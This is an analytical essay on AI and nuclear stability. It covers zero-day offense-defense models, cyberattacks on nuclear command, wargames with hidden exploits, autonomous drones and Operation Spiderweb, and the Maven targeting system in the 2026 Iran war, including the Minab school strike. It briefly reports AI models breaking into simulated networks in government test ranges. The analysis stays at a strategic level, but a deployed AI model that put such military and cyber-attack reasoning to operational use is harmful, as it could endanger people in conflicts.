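In the long run, better tools might help defenders more. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, examined what happens when attacker and defender both increase their efforts. They modelled two cases in detail, ground invasions and the search for zero-days, which are flaws that an attacker knows about and the software's makers and users do not. In the zero-day model, a program has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D. If the two searches are independent, then on average:

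**zero-days = A × (1 − D/N)**

The defender has found a share D/N of all the flaws, so the same share of the attacker's discoveries is useless. For a program with 100 flaws and two sides that search equally well, the formula gives:

| Flaws each side finds | Found by both | Zero-days left to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 25 | 6 | 19 |
| 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 75 | 56 | 19 |
| 90 | 81 | 9 |
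| 100 | 100 | 0 |

When an attacker and a defender each find only a small share of software flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so better search tools give the attacker more zero-days, which are flaws the defender has missed. Once each side can find more than half the flaws, further improvement helps the defender by leaving the attacker fewer zero-days. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect the same pattern wherever a defender could eventually cover every point of attack.

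They doubt that missile defence works this way, because extra interceptors may get in each other's way before there are enough of them to stop every missile. In their simple model of a missile attack on a ship, doubling both sides' missiles doubles the number that get through. Defenders of computer networks therefore have a reason for hope that missile defenders may not have.

In the model, nobody adds new flaws during the search, which is rarely true of software in use. The two sides' discoveries are also unrelated in the model, but if both sides use similar AI tools, they will tend to find the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this overlap favours the defender. A government with a secret AI model much better than any its rival can use would avoid it.

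The model's most optimistic assumption is that a flaw becomes harmless as soon as the defender finds it. If the defender instead fixes only a share f of the flaws it finds before the attacker can use them, the formula becomes A × (1 − f × D/N). When f is 0.8, the attacker's total peaks at 31 and then falls to 20 by the time both sides have found every flaw. When f is 0.5, the total never falls and ends at 50. In this version of the model, better tools eventually favour the defender only if it fixes more than half of what it finds in time. By this reasoning, a military network that installs updates slowly could become less safe as AI improves, even while the latest commercial software becomes safer.

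Burdette's RAND report, which proposed the fog-of-war machines, is more optimistic, predicting that AI-written code will favour the defence. If AI wrote programs with a fifth as many flaws, N in the model would fall from 100 to 20, and the maximum number of zero-days an equally skilled attacker could hold would fall from 25 to 5.

The RAND view is compatible with Garfinkel and Dafoe's, since it could describe the later part of the curve. But the evidence from 2026 does not yet support the RAND view. The attackers that the NCSC observed were using old weaknesses, which better new code does not remove from old machines. AI also makes code easier to write, so the world may end up with much more code and no fewer flaws in total. And an attacker may need only one way in, so cutting the number of ways in from 25 to 5 might not keep it out.

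RAND's argument is strongest for systems that engineers can rewrite soon, but nuclear forces change slowly. The Minuteman III, for example, has been in service since 1970. The United States began a major modernisation in 2017 that assigned more than $77 billion to replacing old analogue command equipment with digital systems. Engineers could use AI to check the new code before anyone relies on it, but the digital systems will also give an attacker more software to search.

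### Why network attack matters to nuclear powers

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, sensors and communications through which leaders learn of an attack and order the use of nuclear weapons. The American government has worried about the electronic weaknesses of its own system for four decades. The film *WarGames* (1983), in which a teenager accidentally hacks into the American nuclear command system, prompted Ronald Reagan to order a review. The resulting 1984 directive warned that the technology for exploiting such systems was already widespread.

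In the retaliation formula, a missile that never receives its launch order counts as destroyed. An attack on command links could raise p for every missile and submarine at once, much as a single method of detection might expose a whole fleet. The attack might work for only a few hours, which would give the attacker a reason to destroy the weapons it had cut off before the links were restored.

An attack on warning sensors would cause a different fear. Leaders who suspected that someone had tampered with their satellites or radars could not trust an alarm or the lack of one. False alarms are a danger even without tampering.

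The entanglement of nuclear and conventional command makes both problems worse. *Cyber operations and nuclear weapons*, published by the Nautilus Institute, warns that the two now depend on each other and that modern information technology has made the combined system much more complex. A country that broke into a network to read orders to conventional forces could find that the network also carries nuclear orders. The defender could not easily tell which orders the intruder was after. Spying and sabotage can begin with the same covert access, so even a harmless intrusion could look like preparation for a first strike.

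In later work on how network structure affects nuclear use, Schneider (2026) links entanglement and complexity to inadvertent escalation. Centralised hubs make a command network efficient, but they can also create a reason for deliberate escalation.

Secrecy about network attacks prevents rivals from correcting each other's mistakes about their relative strength. A government can parade a missile and still have it afterwards, but if it reveals a way into a rival's network, the rival will close it. Suppose country A has secretly gained the ability to block country B's launch orders. In a crisis, neither backs down, because B believes its deterrent works and A believes B is helpless. A could correct B's mistake only by giving up its advantage. Secrecy also lets a country bluff about access it does not have, and prevents a country without access from proving that it has none. *Cyber operations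 and nuclear weapons* lists this incentive to misrepresent the balance of power among the underappreciated risks of such operations.

### Isolated military systems

None of AISI's ranges imitated a nuclear command system. Governments try to keep the most important parts of such systems apart from public networks, and much of the equipment is specialised. An AI model attacking one would probably have no copy to practise on, and a clumsy attempt could alert the operators. The setup error in Zero Energy matters especially here because it placed the models partly inside the network, whereas getting into an isolated system may require a spy or a compromised supplier. AISI plans to test separately whether models can break in from outside and what they can do once inside.

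Isolating a network does not guarantee its safety. Iran kept the control systems at its Natanz nuclear plant off the internet, but the American and Israeli program Stuxnet still reached them. It used four zero-days in Windows, as Garfinkel and Dafoe note. The successes on Cooling Tower show that models can get through a simulated industrial network, not only an office one, although that range also lacked active defenders. If any government has tested AI against a real nuclear command system, it has kept the results secret. The public evidence indicates that AI has made the work inside a network much easier, but it doesn't show whether AI has made the most isolated networks easier to enter.

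### Wargames with a hidden way in

The course of a crisis may depend as much on what leaders believe about network attacks as on what those attacks can do. Because there is no usable record of attacks on nuclear command, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, used a wargame to study leaders' beliefs. They recruited 580 players at universities, military colleges and other institutions in several countries and divided them into 115 teams. Most players were senior professionals, and roughly one in six had nuclear expertise.

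Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a fictional nuclear state in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirred up an uprising in a border region and claimed the territory. In the second, the neighbour invaded and considered using nuclear weapons first. The teams wrote a plan for each scenario but did not play against a live opponent, so the researchers could compare every team's response to the same events.

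The researchers randomly assigned the teams to four groups. Some teams had an "exploit", a hidden way into the neighbour's nuclear command that would probably stop the neighbour from launching, though for an unknown length of time. Others had a "vulnerability", meaning the neighbour had the same kind of access to their own nuclear command. The remaining teams had both or neither.

| What the team had | Nuclear alert in the first scenario | Used the exploit in the second | Used nuclear weapons in the second |
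|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | had none | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | had none | 0% |

The frightened teams were not the most dangerous, contrary to Schelling's account of crises. No team's plan linked a decision to use nuclear weapons to fear about its own vulnerability. Many players on the teams that had only a vulnerability said it made them more cautious, and some doubted that their weapons would work.

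Players' confidence in hacking did more harm. In the second scenario, 43 teams planned to attack the neighbour's nuclear forces, and 39 of those plans relied on hacking its nuclear command. Nineteen combined the hacking with other attacks, such as air strikes. The brief described the exploit and the vulnerability in nearly the same uncertain terms, yet players tended to trust the exploit and play down the vulnerability. Just over 30 per cent of the teams without an exploit still included one in their plans.

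The danger from the vulnerability developed more slowly, as some teams responded by authorizing lower-ranking commanders to launch nuclear weapons or by automating the launch. One team ordered its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons against either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on its command network. Under that order, a successful hack of the network, or a mistaken report of one, could start a nuclear war.

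The figures for nuclear use rest on few cases. If the groups were about equal in size, roughly six teams with only an exploit and three teams with both used nuclear weapons. That difference could easily be chance. The difference between teams with and without exploits is harder to attribute to chance. If exploits had no effect, the probability that all nine teams that used nuclear weapons would have an exploit would be less than 1 in 500.

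Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the exploit stronger than a real one is likely to be. They consider such access improbable unless a country's nuclear command is highly centralised and has very few backups. Players in a three-hour game also risk nothing, and the teams never learned whether their exploit had worked. The games therefore provide good evidence of what people are tempted to do with such a weapon, but only weak evidence of how a war would go. They were under way by 2019, long before a model could take over a hardened network for $168. A leader who has read the results from December might trust an exploit even more than the players did.

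A nuclear power can reduce the temptation by building a command network with fewer central hubs and more routes for orders. Schneider and colleagues recommend this because an attacker who doubts that an exploit will work has less reason to build a war plan on it. Unlike a national missile shield, a secure command network protects only the ability to retaliate, so it should not alarm a rival. Washington should even welcome Moscow and Beijing using AI to find and fix the vulnerabilities in their own networks, by the logic that Robert McNamara applied to Soviet missiles.

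A mutual promise to leave nuclear command networks alone would be cheaper but harder to trust. Neither side could verify that the other was keeping it, because satellites cannot detect exploits the way they can count missile silos. In the second scenario, 92 per cent of the teams that knew their neighbour could do the same to them still used their exploit.

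## Cheap autonomous drones

Small drones can get better AI almost as quickly as hacking tools can. Many use commercial parts and cost between a few hundred and tens of thousands of dollars, and manufacturers can easily update the software when an enemy finds a way to jam them. Horowitz, in *Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web Shows Future of Drone Warfare*, attributes up to 80 per cent of front-line casualties in Ukraine to short-range attack drones. But a weapon can transform a conventional war without threatening any country's nuclear deterrent.

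### Flying the last 500 metres alone

The typical attack drone in Ukraine is a first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot steers by watching video from its camera. After a visit there, Scharre (2024) reported in *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence* that most drones depended completely on the link to their pilots, so both armies had started jamming it. Jamming the link near a target doesn't protect the target from a drone that can finish its attack without a pilot.

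Ukraine now uses cheap autonomous drones in combat. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, which dozens of Ukrainian units use. The pilot flies the drone towards the target and selects it on a screen, and a small onboard computer then steers for up to the last 500 metres. The computer runs a neural network trained on hours of combat footage to recognise tanks, other vehicles and flying objects. The network is far simpler than a large language model. Russia also uses AI-enabled drones.

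The manufacturer says humans choose the targets, but its founder told NPR that the same kind of software could also let a drone choose them. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027.

AI could also coordinate many drones so that they arrive together and do not all attack the same target. The evidence for this is weaker, because research on battles between large swarms relies heavily on simulation. *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (2026) checks its model of swarm combat against other simulations and cautions that the model must be calibrated with experimental data before it is used to predict how real drones would perform.

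### Quantity against quality

Burdette's RAND report argues that AI will favour large numbers of cheap weapons over small numbers of excellent ones. In its main example, which ScienceBlog recounts, 950 simpler drones defeat 300 superb autonomous jets, even though each jet is nine times as good as each drone at destroying enemy aircraft.

The result comes from a model that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War. In the model, each side loses aircraft at a rate equal to the number of enemy aircraft multiplied by their quality, meaning how many kills each one makes per minute. If J is the number of jets left and D the number of drones left, the drones' losses per minute are proportional to 9 × J and the jets' losses to D. It follows that 9 × J² − D² stays the same throughout the battle, so whichever side has the larger term at the start will win. This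 is Lanchester's square law:

**fighting strength = quality × number²**

The number of aircraft is squared because a larger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's shots over more targets. The jets have a strength of 9 × 300² = 810,000 and the drones 1 × 950² = 902,500. When the last jet falls, about 304 drones remain, which is the square root of the difference between the two strengths.

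Each jet destroys aircraft at nine times the rate that each drone does, but as the number of jets falls, they destroy fewer drones per minute. Over the whole battle they destroy 646 drones, or about two for each jet lost. ScienceBlog wrongly describes the jets as killing nine aircraft for every one they lose, which would mean that 300 jets could destroy 2,700 drones.

RAND based the ninefold advantage on a comparison of fighter aircraft from 1945. Germany's Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, was roughly nine times as lethal as the American P-51 Mustang, so by the square law three times as many Mustangs would have cancelled its advantage. RAND's analysts think a ninefold advantage is about the largest edge in quality one advanced military could have over another.

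ScienceBlog writes that the cheaper swarm wins "every time", but small changes to the example reverse the result.

| Change to the example | Winner | Aircraft left |
|---|---|---|
| None | Drones | 304 |
| The jets' side has 17 more jets | Jets | 15 |
| 100 drones fail to arrive | Jets | 99 |
| The drones arrive in two groups of 475, one after the other | Jets | 200 |
| Aircraft fight only in one-on-one duels | Jets | 194 |

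Splitting the drones into two groups matters because the square law assumes that every aircraft can shoot at any enemy throughout the battle. Coordination software that brought all 950 drones to the same place at the same time would therefore decide the outcome. In one-on-one duels, extra drones have to wait, and strength is quality multiplied by number rather than by number squared. Some analysts use an exponent of 1.5, between the two laws, for modern warfare. With that exponent, it would take about 1,300 drones to match the jets.

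The law leaves out other things that matter in air combat. It assumes that neither side receives reinforcements, as *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) notes, and it ignores weapon range. *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026) simulated an attack by one swarm on another and found that if the defenders' weapons had too short a range, the attacking swarm fought as if it were 10 to 100 times larger. That figure applies only to the simulated scenario, but jets with long-range missiles might destroy many drones before the rest could fire.

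RAND's argument about cost is stronger than its example. A robotic fighter similar to the experimental American XQ-58 Valkyrie would cost an estimated 4.7 times less than a crewed Chinese J-20, partly because it needs no cockpit or ejection seat. Its owner could also store it for years like a missile and would have no pilot to train. At that price, 950 robotic fighters would cost as much as 202 crewed ones, so a side with 950 robots could outnumber a side with 300 crewed fighters and still spend less. That saving would disappear if the price advantage fell to about 3.2 times. Designers tend to add features, and *Updating Augustine’s Law*, a study of fighter prices by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), warns of cost growth in autonomous aircraft as well.

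### Operation Spiderweb

A conventional weapon creates a nuclear risk if it can destroy nuclear forces or the sensors that warn of an attack on them, or if it drives a nuclear-armed country towards defeat. Ukraine tested the first possibility on 1 June 2025, when it attacked the bases of Russia's long-range bombers in Operation Spiderweb. Lanchester's law does not apply to an attack on parked bombers, because it describes a fight in which both sides are shooting.

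The Ukrainian security service spent 18 months preparing the attack. According to CSIS's *How Ukraine's Operation "Spider's Web" Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*, it smuggled about 150 small drones into Russia, hid them in wooden cabins on cargo trucks and reportedly hired Russian drivers who did not know what they were carrying. The drivers parked near the bases, the cabin roofs opened by remote control, and 117 drones took off. One of the bases, Belaya, is in Siberia, more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. The drones hit aircraft at four bases. The attack on a fifth, Ukrainka, failed because the munitions exploded on the way, according to Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025).

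Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, including about a third of the bombers that Russia uses to launch cruise missiles. Outside analysts found less damage. Janes confirmed at least 22 aircraft heavily damaged or destroyed, according to Missile Matters' *Did Ukraine Undermine Russia's Strategic Deterrent?*. The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb* reported that satellite images confirmed 15 destroyed and drone footage showed up to 23 hit. *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* (Liang, 2025) puts the most likely toll at seven Tu-95MS bombers, four Tu-22M3 bombers and one cargo aircraft, close to the American estimate of around ten destroyed.

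These counts differ partly because some of the aircraft hit may be repairable, or may already have been unfit to fly. The Insider judged the most credible estimate to be 12 to 14 bombers out of service, at least temporarily, or up to 15 per cent of the fleet. Even by the lowest counts, the damage was worth far more than the drones, which cost $600 to $1,000 each. All 117 would have cost at most $117,000, excluding the cost of 18 months of covert work.

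### How much AI the attack used

People flew most or all of the drones. Pilots outside Russia controlled them through Russian mobile-phone networks, and ArduPilot, a free autopilot program popular with hobbyists, kept them stable when the signal lagged. Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) cites reports that Ukraine also trained AI on old Russian aircraft in museums to help direct the drones to weak spots.

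Accounts differ on whether any drone finished its attack without human control. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers*, written within days of the attack, states that drones independently located and struck their targets. The other CSIS analysis finds no public confirmation of this, and CEPA's *Ukraine attack the Spider’s Web still needs humans* finds no direct evidence that AI guided the final approach. The Ukrainian security service said it combined AI with manual control and that some drones switched to AI when they lost their signal, according to TWZ's *Confirmed Losses Of Russian Aircraft Mount After Ukrainian Drone Assault*. The service had an interest in making its drones sound advanced, but such an automatic backup is plausible.

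The attack therefore shows what cheap drones can do with little or no AI. Russia could try to prevent a repeat by shutting off mobile networks near its bases. Better AI would weaken that defence, because a drone that could itself follow a planned route and recognise a bomber would not need the network.

### What the bombers were for

Russia's bombers are a clear case of entanglement because they have both conventional and nuclear roles. They had been launching conventional cruise missiles at Ukrainian cities, which gave Ukraine a strong reason to attack them. But the Tu-95MS is also part of Russia's strategic nuclear force, and New START counted it as such.

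CSIS reports that Russia had about 52 Tu-95MS and 13 Tu-160 bombers for strategic nuclear missions, and that bombers accounted for 586 of its 2,832 strategic warheads. Russia lost seven of those 65 aircraft in the attack, or about 11 per cent. If the bombers' warheads were divided evenly among them, those seven accounted for about 2 per cent of all Russian strategic warheads. The non-bomber warheads were on land-based missiles and submarines, which the attack did not hit.

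Russia cannot easily replace the aircraft because it no longer builds the Tu-95MS or the Tu-22M3. A year later, the annual review *Russian Nuclear Weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) found that upgrades to Russia's bombers were significantly delayed. *Russia's arsenal of medium-range ballistic missiles Oreshnik is beginning to look significant* (Kyrychevskyi) reports that the review counted 45 Tu-95MS bombers, seven fewer than the estimate from before the attack. The match may be partly coincidence, since the earlier estimate was very uncertain.

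Mobile missile launchers would be a more worrying target than bombers. A small drone cannot break open a silo or reach a submerged submarine, but it might disable a lightly armoured missile truck. To disarm a country this way, an attacker would have to hide drones near every launcher base and strike before the crews drove away. Ukraine needed a year and a half to prepare attacks on five bases, and one of the five failed. If each attack independently had an 80 per cent chance of success, the chance that attacks on ten bases would all succeed would be only 11 per cent. AI could reduce the need for pilots and data links, but someone would still have to smuggle the drones in.

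### Russia's restrained response

Russia's nuclear doctrine allows it to use nuclear weapons if an enemy attack on critical facilities disrupts its nuclear retaliation. According to CSIS, Spiderweb met this condition. That seems doubtful, because losing about 2 per cent of the strategic force would hardly disrupt retaliation. Vladimir Putin told Donald Trump in a call that Russia would respond, but Russia's public reaction was muted and its nuclear posture did not visibly change.

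The Kremlin had also reacted mildly in 2023, when Ukraine destroyed nuclear-capable Tu-22M3 bombers. It was angrier when it suspected Western help. After Ukraine struck early-warning radars in Russia in May 2024, a Russian deputy foreign minister warned Washington that the response might be "asymmetrical". In November 2024, after Ukraine fired Western missiles at conventional targets in Russia, Moscow struck Ukraine with a missile that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads.

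A Carnegie Endowment analysis (2025) concludes that such attacks will not provoke a nuclear response in a local conventional war, because Russian nuclear doctrine is aimed at the United States. The evidence supports a narrower conclusion, because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and Moscow therefore had no reason to fear that a disarming strike would follow the drones. If American drones had burned the same bombers during a crisis between the United States and Russia, Russian leaders would have had to consider whether missiles would follow.

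The country under attack might also have trouble telling who was responsible. Radar can trace a ballistic missile back towards its launch site, but tracing a drone to a truck outside the base would reveal little about which country sent it. Although Ukraine claimed responsibility for Spiderweb, the Russian Foreign Ministry still alleged that the West had supported it. If the government behind a similar attack kept silent, two nuclear powers could end up blaming each other.

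### Easier attacks or stronger defences

Cheap drones may lower the threshold for war. A government that risks no pilots and spends little on each attack has fewer reasons to hold back. Horowitz argues that low-cost precision strikes are now within reach of almost any state or militant group. American University's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider Web upended traditional rules of war* (2025) describes the operation as a blueprint for smaller militaries facing larger air forces. Nuclear powers may therefore have to worry about attacks on their bases from many more opponents.

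The opposing argument is that drones help defenders. They have helped Ukraine compete with a larger army, and a country that expects an invasion to be slow and to bring heavy losses has less reason to begin one. A defender that can stop an invasion with drones also has less need to threaten nuclear first use, as the United States did during the Cold War to protect Western Europe. Small drones still cannot reach most nuclear weapons.

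The square law complicates this second argument because it favors the side that deploys more drones, which could easily be the invader. Russia launched 472 drones at Ukraine the night before Spiderweb. Drones strengthen a defender only if it can build or buy enough of them.

There is also little evidence that drones make governments more willing to start wars. Ukraine was already fighting for its survival when it planned Spiderweb, and CEPA doubts that Western states, which are less willing to take risks, would have attempted anything similar. Cheap drones seem more likely to widen an existing war, by bringing distant bases within reach, than to start one between nuclear powers. The greatest nuclear danger in such a war may come from attacks on warning radars, which cannot be moved or hidden, because losing them could leave a country less able to detect incoming missiles while it still had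 all of its own.

### How fast countermeasures follow

In Ukraine, each side's countermeasures have pushed the other to change its methods. Jamming made AI guidance more valuable. Russian air defences became much better at stopping Ukraine's larger long-range drones, and CEPA gives this as one reason Ukraine instead smuggled small drones close to the bases for Spiderweb.

Russia quickly moved the surviving bombers. According to the Kyiv Independent's *Russia reportedly redeploys bombers to remote bases following Ukraine’s Operation Spiderweb*, some went to the Far East, including to Ukrainka, the base that Ukraine had failed to hit. Within six weeks, satellite images showed new concrete shelters at two airfields closer to the front (The Moscow Times, 2025). Shelters for the bombers took longer. An image in TWZ's *Russia is building huge protective shelters for its strategic bombers* shows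 them still under construction at Engels Air Base on 20 June 2026, more than a year after the attack.

Shooting down a drone can cost far more than the drone itself. In 2025 the US Army was buying 690 Coyote interceptors at $130,000 each, according to CSIS, which is at least 130 times the price of a Spiderweb drone. A shelter makes more sense for an irreplaceable aircraft, because it protects against many attacks and does not have to detect the drone first. The United States has similar reasons to build shelters. It lacks dense drone defences at home, and roughly half its bombers are in maintenance or otherwise unavailable at any given time, so many could not take off to escape an attack.

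## AI-assisted targeting in the 2026 Iran war

AI can also speed up the staff work of finding a target, checking what it is, choosing a weapon and approving an air strike. These steps have not sped up equally. When the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, American forces could strike about ten times as many targets a day as they could before they had AI, but no public evidence suggests that they could check ten times as many.

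### From sensor to strike

American commanders relied mainly on the Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to sort through drone video. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* gives the fullest public account of how the system works.

Maven first gathers data. In 2024, US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed it data from 179 sources, including satellites, drones, radars and intercepted communications. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it.

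Image-recognition software then searches the pictures for possible targets and draws a yellow box around each one. Analysts are responsible for checking the boxes. According to Pentagon data from 2024 or earlier, cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather. The software has probably improved since.

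A large language model can look for patterns across thousands of these detections. According to press reports, the model used in the Iran war was Anthropic's Claude. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) explains that commanders can ask for a list of one kind of target, such as radar stations or senior officers, ranked by importance.

Once the user picks a target, Maven proposes aircraft or missiles that could hit it and compares their distance, fuel needs and time to strike. The user can order the strike from the same screen and watch the result. Maven can then analyze the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes.

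People decide at three points. An analyst accepts or rejects the label, a commander judges whether the target is military and worth striking, and someone orders the attack. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, American doctrine also includes an optional step, target vetting, in which staff check that the intelligence about a target is accurate.

Maven is thus not an autonomous weapon. David Deptula, a retired air force general, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports this process and AI that controls it. But the distinction matters less if the person approving a strike lacks the time or independent information to question the software. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, quoted by Klare, fears that automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it, could make approval a formality.

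### A target every 86 seconds

The best prewar evidence of Maven's speed comes from exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the more than 2,000 targeting staff from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. An unnamed official credited image recognition with a tenfold increase in targeting speed and language models with a further fivefold increase, which would make targeting 50 times as fast if the gains multiply.

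A gain that large makes checking the slow part of the work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a target used to take ten hours, including half an hour of checking. If AI makes the other nine and a half hours of work 50 times faster, that work takes 11 minutes, and the half-hour check takes up nearly three-quarters of the total. A commander who wants to go even faster then has little left to cut except the check.

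In the first 24 hours of the war, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets, or one every 86 seconds. By 8 April, after 38 days, the total had passed 13,000. The number of teams needed to check targets at a given pace is:

**teams on duty = targets per day × hours per check ÷ 24**

The table assumes that each check takes half an hour and rounds the number of teams up. The first row uses CSIS's statement that 1,000 targets a day was ten times what had been possible before Maven.

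| Pace | Targets per day | Time between targets | Teams on duty day and night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Maven | 100 | 14 minutes | 3 |
| First 24 hours of the war | 1,000 | 86 seconds | 21 |
| Average over 38 days | 342 | 4 minutes | 8 |

Keeping 21 teams on duty around the clock in eight-hour shifts would take 63 teams. The exercise had only 20 people, fewer than one per team.

Officers could have spent more than 86 seconds on each target, because several could work at once and CENTCOM had reviewed targets before the war. A thousand half-hour checks take 500 hours, which ten teams working eight hours a day could finish in a week. Lack of time is therefore a poor excuse for an error about a building that was already on file, though a better one for errors about targets that analysts found during the fighting.

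Faster targeting also leads to more mistakes unless accuracy improves. If a force wrongly chooses one target in 1,000, it will average one such mistake every ten days at 100 strikes a day, and one a day at 1,000 strikes a day.

### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, a missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, southern Iran, killing mostly children. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed. The building had once belonged to the naval base beside it, which American missiles also struck that day.

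The New York Times (2026) reported that by 11 March a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. The Trump administration had still not admitted this by mid-October, according to *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026). Explanations of what went wrong come from unnamed officials and other sources speaking to the press.

Most of them begin with old data. In 2019 an American analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded the change in a digital tool, but the tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry. The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times investigation, adds that the database dates from the 1980s, still depends heavily on manual entry, and should have been replaced with an automated system years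 ago.

Sources also told CNN that officers, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings in the Pentagon's target-development software to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.

Accounts differ more on AI's role. In March, officials told The New York Times that people had made the error and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* agreed. Six months later, officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review described a series of preventable failures that included overreliance on Palantir's AI system, according to Torpey's *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (2026). Both explanations could be true. The data could have been wrong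 before any AI used it, and a polished display could have made officers less inclined to doubt it. Without seeing the review, outsiders cannot tell how much weight the investigators gave to AI.

Al-Monitor (2026) reports that Palantir and the Pentagon declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war. But Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said in March that people would remember the war as the first large operation "really driven" by AI, according to Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026). His statement does not establish what happened at Minab, because software can drive a campaign without causing a particular error in it.

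Anthropic and the Pentagon had fallen out because the company refused to drop contract terms restricting the use of Claude for fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Trump told federal agencies to stop doing business with Anthropic, but the military reportedly used Claude in the attack on Iran anyway (Fortune, 2026). Neither restriction covers a program like Maven, in which people approve the strikes.

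The Pentagon has released very little. Investigators of the school strike gave their findings to CENTCOM in April, and an official there attributed the delay to failures that went back years and needed further study, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Bloomberg reported that officials intended to hold the report until after the midterm elections of 3 November. As of 26 November, the Pentagon had not published it.

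A half-hour check might have saved the school if the reviewers had looked at current information about the site. Semafor notes that public information showed a school there and that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. Reviewers could have seen the change by comparing old and new images, but rereading the old file would have given them little reason to doubt it.

American forces have made similar mistakes without using Maven. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, cites a 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people, and a 2021 strike there that killed ten civilians. The Pentagon's staffing decisions support her argument that the institution is to blame. About 200 people used to work on its programme to reduce civilian harm, which, according to ProPublica, included detailed mapping of where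 civilians were before an attack. The Intercept (2026) reports that the programme's central office shrank from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year. The Intercept's sources say the Pentagon has also barred the office from investigating Minab. The military's ability to find targets therefore outgrew its ability to check them, partly because the technology improved and partly because the Pentagon cut the staff who did the checking.

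### The same methods against a nuclear power

Fast conventional targeting could weaken crisis stability by leaving a nuclear-armed opponent less time to work out what is happening. If the opponent has 500 radars, air-defence batteries and command posts that protect both its nuclear and conventional forces, an attacker that can strike 100 targets a day needs five days to hit them all. The opponent's leaders have several days to consider what the attacker wants, and perhaps to negotiate. At 1,000 targets a day, the same campaign takes 12 hours, and the leaders may have to decide whether a nuclear attack is coming before they know what they have lost.

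The pace of strikes depends on how many aircraft and missiles the attacker has within range, as well as on its software. After three weeks, the American campaign in Iran had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to CSIS figures cited by Al-Monitor. But the pace was highest on the first day, which matters most in a crisis.

The choice of targets would also alarm a nuclear power. The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and American forces hit more than 2,000 command-and-control targets in the first 38 days. A nuclear-armed country could see attacks like these as an attempt to prevent retaliation, whatever the attacker intended. A government that feared such attacks might let junior commanders launch nuclear weapons on their own authority, as some of the vulnerable teams in Schneider and colleagues' wargames did. After Khamenei's death, his son took over and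 Iran kept fighting; in a nuclear-armed state, the successor would also inherit the arsenal.

Conventional strikes could also destroy missile launchers, but finding a launcher that has left its base is much harder than hitting a known target quickly.

An error like the one reported at Minab could be far more dangerous in such a war. A database that for seven years did not record that a naval building had become a school could also fail to record the arrival of nuclear missiles at a base once used only for conventional ones. An attacker that struck the base would not know it had hit nuclear forces, nor would the victim know the strike was a mistake. A prompt and believable admission might calm the victim. According to Torpey, some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States had hit the school at Minab, yet the government made no such admission for months.

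Fast targeting may also encourage leaders to start wars they expect to finish quickly. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory, and that the Iran war had surprised them. By July the head of CENTCOM, Admiral Brad Cooper, had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. But in late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers that tried to pass through the Strait of Hormuz.

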